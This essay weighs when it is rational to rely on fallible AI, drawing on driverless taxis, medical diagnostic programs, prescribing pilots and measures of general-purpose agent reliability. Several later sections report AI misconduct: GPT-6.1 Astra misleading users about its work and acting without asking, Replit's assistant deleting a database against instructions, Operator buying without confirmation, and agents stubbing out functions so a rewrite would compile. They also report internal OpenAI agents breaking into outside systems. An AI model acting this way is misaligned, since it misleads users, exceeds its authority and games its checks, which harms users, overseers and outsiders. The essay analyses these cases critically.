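A program can be safer on average than people even if it has bugs that its maker can't yet remove. According to Waymo, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and its cars have 0.67. A new bug that caused one extra injury crash per million miles would have caused about 270 over the distance the cars have driven so far, yet they would still have 56% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A lower average crash rate therefore shows that the program's bugs together do less harm than human failings, but it doesn't rule out a serious bug.

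Neither bug appears in the averages. The school bus violations hurt nobody, so they add nothing to a count of crashes. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that the IIHS studied, so an excellent record in the city was not evidence that the program could drive on a freeway.

Whether it is rational to rely on a driverless taxi depends on the trip as well as the company. There is good evidence that a Waymo is less likely to crash than an average human driver on the streets of Phoenix or San Francisco, and reasonable evidence that it is less likely to crash there than a professional. There is no comparable evidence for freeways, where no company currently offers driverless rides. Waymo's bugs do not make it irrational to ride in one, just as the existence of drunk drivers does not make it irrational to take an ordinary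 taxi.

People outside the car, such as the children at the bus stop, have to be considered separately. If Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, the children are better off with the program despite the bug. If the cars pass stopped buses more often, Waymo owes it to the children to keep its cars away from them until it finds a repair that works. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet.

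## Diagnostic programs compared with physicians

It is harder to compare a diagnostic program with a doctor than a self-driving taxi with a human driver, because specialists often disagree about whether a patient got the right treatment, while it is usually clear whether a taxi has crashed. Researchers at Stanford University made a serious attempt at the medical comparison in the 1970s with MYCIN, Cherniak's example of a program that outperformed doctors but was not used in clinics.

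### How MYCIN worked and how well it did

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. For example, if the bacteria in a patient's blood are rod-shaped and fail to hold a standard laboratory dye, and the patient has serious burns, there is weak evidence that the bacteria are *Pseudomonas*. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that the program reasoned backwards from a goal. To find out whether C was true, it looked for a rule of the form "if B, then C", then for a rule that would establish B, and so on until it reached a fact it could get only by asking the doctor.

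*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the MYCIN program with people at prescribing drugs for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Seven Stanford doctors and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed drugs, with any books they liked and no time limit. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, including what the hospital had actually given, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

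| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (63%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44 (56%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Specialist in training | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The hospital's actual treatment | 46 (58%) | 7 | 0 |
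| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings, a difference that chance could easily explain. It missed no infections in ten cases, which shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about one in four. The hospital also missed none, partly because it gave most patients two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough. The raters accepted little more than half of the faculty specialists' prescriptions, so even experts had no agreed standard for judging whether the program was right.

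The test also left out much of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down what mattered. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy pointed out that if MYCIN were told a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of cholera long before. So the study supports relying on MYCIN to choose drugs for meningitis when a competent person has described the case, but it doesn't support relying on it as a doctor.

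### Why no hospital used it

MYCIN's builders never tried the program on hospital wards, so doctors had no chance to refuse it. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they write that they expected doctors to find it unacceptable for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice. Cherniak seems to have thought instead that doctors were being cautious.

To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. This could take up to an hour when the machine was busy, which may be too long for a patient with bacterial meningitis. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The project was losing two of its specialists, money for extending the program was hard to get, and its builders wanted to work on newer ideas. They stopped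 developing MYCIN in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

Legal concerns might have become a problem later. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that doctors knew of legal guidelines against prescribing a drug without understanding why it was appropriate. MYCIN's list of rules partly addressed this concern.

The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, is the best evidence that convenience mattered. It advised on chemotherapy, and doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. They spent five to seven minutes at the terminal instead of filling out a form by hand, and they could change the program's recommendations. ONCOCIN had an easier job than MYCIN because it followed written treatment plans, so the comparison isn't perfect. But these doctors evidently did not object to AI as such. MYCIN's absence from clinics is therefore weak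 evidence that a rational society would leave intelligent programs in the laboratory.

### Simple formulas and expert judgement

Formulas much simpler than MYCIN had matched or beaten experts' predictions for decades before it was built. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formula did about as well or better in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to nearly half of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16%.

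These formulas can be very crude. In the 1960s Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to decide from personality test scores whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. Adding three of the scores and subtracting two others gave the right answer 70% of the time.

Cherniak warned readers not to read too much into such victories. People are so bad at reasoning with base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with, that he was not surprised that crude formulas did better. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. When Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard almost the same question in 1978, nearly half answered 95%.

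Cherniak was right that beating doctors at this kind of task does not show that a program is intelligent. But a patient choosing between the program and a doctor needs to know which is right more often, even if doctors do the task poorly. His warning is stronger as a point about scope, because the formulas outperform doctors on a question that someone has already defined, using measurements that someone has already chosen.

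Meehl saw this limit himself. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, since its author had no reason to include broken legs. But experts who may overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and are often less accurate than if they had followed it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

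Modern programs have had much better tests than MYCIN. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every X-ray. In AI-supported screening, a program marked suspicious areas and rated the risk of cancer, and then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported method reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

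*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (January 2026), gives the final results. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
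| Cancers found later, within about two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether more cancers would be missed at screening and appear before the next one if the program was used. They had decided in advance that the program would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with the program, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the program passed. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, although the press release that ecancer reproduced attributes it to the program.

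The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is also less impressive than it looks. With the program, radiologists found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra ones would probably have been found after the two years, and finding those early may save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The next rounds of screening should help show how many of each there were.

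At least one radiologist read every image, so people remained answerable for each result. The program could not clear a woman or call her back for tests. But it determined who got a second reader, so a cancer that it wrongly rated as low risk had one less chance of being seen. The trial used one program and one type of X-ray machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. For clinics with similar equipment and staff, the trial is good evidence that the program can safely take over part of the work, even though nobody can follow how it arrives at a rating. London's defence of opaque tools in medicine fits this case well.

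### A language model in Kenyan clinics

General language models can be used for much more than reading X-rays. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a trial of one in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years' training. The researchers randomly gave about half of 103 officers a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. It cost about four cents a patient.

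Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These figures are misleading because the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not show whether the tool helps patients, though reviewers found no sign that it harmed them.

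This result is disappointing because other measures had favored the tool. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* describes an earlier study by OpenAI and the clinics' owner, Penda Health, which covered nearly 40,000 visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Expert reviewers in the trial also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool more highly. But most people who visit such a clinic recover regardless of what the officer writes down, and two weeks is too short for some of the benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. If sent home, such a child might not have counted as a treatment failure for months.

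The tool could only advise clinicians, who kept full responsibility, as ReachMD notes. Patients did not see it. This kind of evidence also arrives slowly. The trial's results came out in June 2026, when OpenAI had already released several newer models, and they do not necessarily apply to those models.

### Programs that act without a doctor

Since 2018, American clinics have been able to use IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and diagnoses damage from diabetes by itself. In the trial that led to its approval, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It can only refer a patient to an eye specialist or advise a return visit in a year, and it does not check for other eye diseases. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes it, has argued that the maker of such a program should accept liability for its diagnoses.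 The program misses about one case in eight, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination and would otherwise get no diagnosis.

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which a program from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The program checks the existing prescription and asks the patient about side effects and changes in her health. It may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. A physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the program may act alone, after which physicians review a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

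Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its pilot of Doctronic's program. The state refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was approving every prescription renewal. A doctor was still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

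Origo reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, it would have renewed about 65 prescriptions against the reviewing doctor's judgement. It did not recommend renewal for the other 280, and the doctors thought it too cautious in about 87 of these. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that, in analyses supplied by Doctronic for the first months, none of the reported disagreements was rated worse than a minor-to-moderate risk.

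It is hard to say whether 65 is a lot. Two doctors would also disagree about some renewals, just as the specialists who rated MYCIN disagreed with each other, but the pilot's published figures don't show how often. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the program should need access to a patient's health record, and similarly compares the information the program has with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription.

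The 250 checks are too few for a dangerous drug. If doctors found no serious mistakes in them, the rule of three would show only that the program's rate of serious mistakes is below 1.2% of renewals. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks. The later sampling can build up such evidence, but it would miss nine out of ten patients whom the program harmed.

A second Utah pilot lets a program prescribe new medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app examines a patient's face and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then at least 10% every month. Finding no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions would show only that the program's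 error rate is below about 3%, but this is a reasonable standard when the likely harm is dry or peeling skin.

Nolla is less satisfactory on answerability. Its prescriptions each carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. The name gives a pharmacist someone to call, but it would be odd to blame a clinician for a decision she neither made nor saw. If no person makes the decision, the company has to answer for it, as it would under product liability.

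### A doctor as supervisor

Most hospitals prefer a compromise in which the program advises and a doctor decides. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people did better with AI than without it. On average, though, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, contrary to the common assumption that the pair will do better than either. The combination tended to do better than both when the people were better than the program, and worse than the program alone when the program was better.

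A study of diagnosis the same year fits this pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to solve. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference works. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use it therefore gained little from advice that was usually better than their own judgement. The study does not show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors, because the cases were again summaries that somebody else had prepared.

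Some simple algebra explains why supervision can fail. Suppose that the program's advice is wrong with probability *q*, that the doctor corrects a share *d* of the wrong advice, and that she overrules a share *o* of the correct advice and gets those cases wrong. She reduces the number of errors only if

*qd* > (1 − *q*)*o*

If a program is wrong in 5% of cases and a radiologist corrects half of its mistakes, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overrules fewer than 2.6% of its correct answers. If the program is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit falls to 0.5%. A supervisor therefore has more difficulty improving on a program as it becomes more accurate. But this calculation counts every error equally. A radiologist who calls back a few extra healthy women but catches some cancers the program missed may be well worth having even if she adds to the total number of errors.

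Doctors often fail to correct wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. By the formula, the most experienced group would reduce errors only if the program was wrong more than 28% of the time. The test used fine categories, so many of these errors would have been small, but nobody should count on a supervisor to catch most of a program's mistakes.

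The Kenyan officers had the opposite problem. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, and the experts judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe to some degree. The officers followed only a fifth of the warnings completely and ignored almost a quarter. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases. Patients don't benefit from good warnings that officers ignore, which may help explain why the patients' results hardly changed.

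A clinic can depend less on the doctor's judgement of the program by having her write down her own diagnosis before she sees the program's. The program then can't influence her first opinion, and she knows to re-examine the cases where the two diagnoses differ. This takes her longer than approving a suggestion, and clinics often buy the program to save time.

### When doctors get out of practice

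Relying on a doctor to supervise the program also means assuming that she will stay as skilled as she was before it arrived. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues questioned this assumption in a 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced a program for spotting growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the program arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without the program, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

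The doctors may have lost some skill because they came to rely on the program to draw their eyes to growths. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not prove it, because it was not a randomised trial and something else may have changed. Even in examinations that used the program, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than before the program was introduced. Perhaps the later patients were healthier or the doctors were busier.

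If the decline in physicians' detection rates without the program is real, it should be weighed against the program's benefits. Randomised trials have found that programs of this kind raise the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points on average. The Polish clinics used theirs in roughly half of examinations. At that rate, a gain of 8 points in examinations with the program adds 4 points overall, and a loss of 6 points in the rest subtracts 3, leaving a net gain of 1 point. A clinic that measured only the examinations with the program would think its overall gain was 4 points.

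The same applies to a program that hands difficult cases to a person. If the person who takes over gets 1% of her cases wrong, the earlier program with an alarm is only slightly better than a more reliable program without one. If lack of practice raised her error rate to 2%, the expected loss per use would rise from 0.99 to 1.58, and the program with the alarm would no longer be the better choice. She would probably also notice fewer of the program's mistakes.

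A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them work without the program on some days. Patients examined on those days would go without the program's help so that other patients would have a competent doctor when it failed, and the hospital should tell them why. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations with known answers. This would disadvantage no patient, but nobody has shown that it is enough to preserve the skill.

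## General-purpose AI agents and the decision to withhold them

Cherniak asked about a program with the full range of human abilities, whereas MYCIN only chose drugs and Waymo's program only drives. The closest programs today are general-purpose AI agents, which use a language model and tools such as a web browser and a code editor to carry out tasks in many steps. The same agent can compare insurance policies and repair a website. Nobody has verified any of these agents. If Cherniak's "peculiar possibility" has come true, we would expect some developer to have withheld such an agent because of bugs the developer could not rule out.

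### Long tasks and high success rates

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed at a stated rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of that time.

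In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. METR's current tasks don't allow reliable estimates above 16 hours. At an 80% success rate the horizon is only a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. So someone who needs that success rate can rely on the model only for jobs that take an expert about a morning.

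Earlier models had a similar gap. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR could not confidently measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%. By the rule of three, showing a success rate of 99% takes about 300 consecutive successes on tasks of similar length. METR's enlarged collection has 228 tasks of all lengths.

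### An agent's half-life

To estimate higher success rates from so few tasks, someone has to assume a shape for the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

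*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, with *h* as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks will complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The horizon for a success rate *p* is ln *p*/ln 0.5 times *h*, which is about a third of *h* at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. Ord thought the model fitted METR's data because a long task is a chain of short ones, and agents seldom recover from a mistake in any of them.

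For Mythos Preview, the model predicts an 80% horizon of just over five hours, which is too long. Two more flexible curves can match both of METR's figures. The Weibull curve, (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*), has a hazard that falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. METR itself uses the log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). If the two horizons are exactly 16 and 3 hours, *k* is about 0.68 and *β* about 0.83, and the curves give these horizons:

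| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 59 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

On all three curves, a model that has a 50% chance of completing two days' work can complete only a few minutes' work with 99% reliability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. For METR's human testers it was about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on tasks much longer than that horizon and worse on much shorter ones. With these values, the person would have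 a 20% chance of success at ten times the horizon, compared with 6% for the agent. At a tenth of the horizon, the person would have a 74% chance and the agent 84%.

The human testers completed only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, although people working on unfamiliar problems for a study may do worse than professionals in their own jobs.

The falling hazard may be an illusion, as Ord mentioned in his first paper. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard is constant within every task. But across all the tasks, the agent fails 28% in the first hour and only 7% of those left in the eleventh, because nearly all the tasks left by then are easy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's, however accurate, cannot show that the hazard falls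 within a task. Using repeated attempts at the same tasks, Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly fell, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models. That evidence depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm.

The shape of the curve matters most at the success rates that a professional's clients would expect. In Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic, and the data don't show which is right. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Premise 2, that nobody can estimate an intelligent program's failure rate well, is therefore more convincing for general-purpose agents than for taxis, which can drive millions of miles doing the same kind of work.

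### Failing at random and failing predictably

An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing eight different tasks chosen at random. The chance may be much higher if its user gives it the same task eight times. Suppose one agent always fails at a tenth of tasks and always succeeds at the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing each time, whatever the task. If the user wants the same sales report every week for eight weeks, the first agent has a 90% chance of getting all eight right, and the second has a 43% chance.

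The first agent is also much easier to keep away from work it gets wrong. If its report is right in the first week, she can rely on it for the other seven weeks, and if it is wrong, she can write the reports herself. A good report from the second agent gives her no evidence about whether the next one will be good.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So 43% is probably too pessimistic for a repeated task, though it is still the right estimate for eight unrelated tasks.

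Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from average success. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough attempts, the predictable agent in the example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64, even though both succeed 90% of the time.

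The researchers gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. All the models were only modestly consistent, and the newest were not reliably more consistent on both sets. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents usually coped when a tool broke down, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

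Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially, but a combined score for reliability rose only a little. Newer models' stated confidence did come closer to their actual success rate, and they broke the customer service rules less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The combined score depends on how the researchers weighted its parts. They also did not test people, so the study can't show that a human assistant would have been more consistent. But it does support their conclusion that an agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.

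### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex, in October 2026. The model was supposed to solve harder problems with less human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the release, and it gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

The model was in some ways better than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to avoid or abandon work. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two respects: it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it sometimes carried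 on without asking them, and used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. Chow's rule for handing over difficult cases shows why the two are hard to balance. If an interruption costs the user $2 and an action she would have forbidden costs her $1,000, the agent should ask first whenever the chance that she would object is above 0.2%. Asking more often than this wastes her time, while asking less often exposes her to losses she did not agree to, and the agent has no complete list of what she would object to.

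False reports make this worse because the quickest way to check an agent is to read its summary of what it did. If the user can't rely on the summary, she has to inspect the work itself, which can take so long that the agent no longer saves her time.

This case is the closest to what Cherniak imagined, but OpenAI withheld the model for a slightly different reason. Cherniak worried about bugs that nobody had found, whereas OpenAI's testers had found these problems. The company was applying something like premise 3, since its tests showed that the bad cases were not rare enough. It also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which nobody had verified either. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, had come out the week before. OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, so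 it has rejected one version of a program rather than this kind of program.

### Error, overstepping and misuse

Developers may withhold an agent for different reasons. It may make errors, such as adding up an invoice wrongly. It may do something the user did not authorize, even if it achieves what she wanted. Or it may work correctly for someone who wants to do harm.

Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases from 2025 in which AI agents overstepped. Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. GPT-2 is a well-known earlier case of a model being withheld because of possible misuse. OpenAI withheld the full version of this language model in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, then released it that November.

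Cherniak foresaw the problem of error. His taxi passenger worries that the program will drive badly, not that a criminal will use it. A program with fewer bugs is more useful to a criminal, so proving a program correct would remove Cherniak's reason for keeping it in the laboratory but might strengthen the case for withholding it to prevent misuse.

Overstepping is harder to classify. We could call it a bug, because the agent departs from a specification that the user never wrote down. Someone who asks a colleague to book the cheapest flight doesn't add that he must not use her boss's credit card. Cherniak's remark that people can't fully state their goals applies here too. But limiting what the agent can access helps prevent overstepping, while it does little to prevent ordinary errors. An agent with no access to a credit card can't charge it, however strangely it interprets its instructions,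 but it can still book the wrong flight for someone to pay for.

I don't know of any leading general-purpose agent that a developer has publicly withheld only because it might contain undiscovered bugs. This is weak evidence about what is rational, since developers earn money from releasing models, and a company that drops a model because it makes too many mistakes has little reason to announce it. Still, hundreds of millions of people use unverified language models, and most of their uses are reasonable by the cost-benefit rule. Little is at stake if a program suggests a dull recipe, and the cook can read it before buying the ingredients.

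### A million lines that nobody read in full

Programmers now also rely on agents for substantial work. Bun is a program for running and building software in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It consisted largely of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. When they forgot to, or released the same memory twice, Bun leaked memory or crashed. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, rejects code that contains them.

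Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun in May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he has an interest in the project looking good. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The change added about a million lines, too many for him to read them all, so he relied mostly on other checks:

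| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | All the code | About 16,000 errors at one stage |
| Other copies of the model | Each change, usually with two reviewers | Many bugs, including memory released twice |
| Bun's existing tests | 60,624 tests on Linux, with 1.39 million individual checks | Failures in 972 test files at first, none at the end |
| Sumner | Much of the code and the reviewers' work | Faults in the process, which he corrected |

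The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This probably made them more useful, like the bug-hunting reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

The tests mattered most. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they ran on the new version of Bun just as they had on the old one. In his blog post on the rewrite, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) regards them as a conformance suite, a set of tests for whether a program meets a standard. The new version was supposed to do whatever the old one did, so Bun had something close to a specification. A computer could check this repeatedly with little effort, whereas nobody has such tests for driving a taxi or handling someone's correspondence.

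Even so, the agents sometimes satisfied the wording of a request without doing what Sumner wanted. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones. Empty functions compile, so this resembles the division program that leaves all the sweets on the table. Sumner told the reviewers to reject suspicious workarounds, and he confirmed that the tests were running before he accepted the new version.

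### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, and Bun's team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one place, the Zig code did a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes checks of that kind from the finished product, so the step ran only in the version that developers use to find bugs.

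Another bug reduced the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit, which made Bun crash. A third only made Bun print a stray letter after some package names, so that "oxfmt" became "oxfmtr". The consequences of undetected bugs can therefore be very uneven.

Cherniak reported a rate of one bug in 100 statements. At that rate, counting each line as a statement, the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust would contain 7,800 bugs. The 19 known bugs amount to one in about 41,000 lines. This comparison favors the agents, because the 19 include only new bugs that someone had noticed. The translation also copied old bugs, one of which could crash the new version. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.1*, reports that the first update after the official release fixed 202 issues, but we can't use them to estimate the translation's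 error rate without knowing how many came from it.

After accepting the translation, the team looked for problems that the original test suite might have missed. It ran 11 rounds of automated security review. It also fed 100 billion unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data, which led to about 15 corrections. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software, tested the new version on a memory leak it had encountered. The old version exceeded 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds of the test, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes even after 4,096.

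The team also raised the stakes gradually. Developers could first try a preview while the old version was still available, and Anthropic began using the new version in its own programming tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison checked the tool on his own computer and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. The official release came later that summer. Nobody had proved the translation correct, but most bugs would show up as a crash or a failed program, and a developer could go back to the old version, which made failures easier to undo than a taxi crash.

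### When the laboratory is not a safe place

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can harm outsiders even if their makers don't release them, contrary to what Cherniak's phrase "laboratory curiosity" suggests. During a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Digital Trends, the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had also targeted their websites, though less extensively. Cancelling a product launch would not have protected any of these organizations, because OpenAI was running the agents internally.

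Like the pedestrian in front of a taxi, these organisations had not agreed to the risk, so OpenAI has to count their losses as well as its own when deciding whether a test is worth running.

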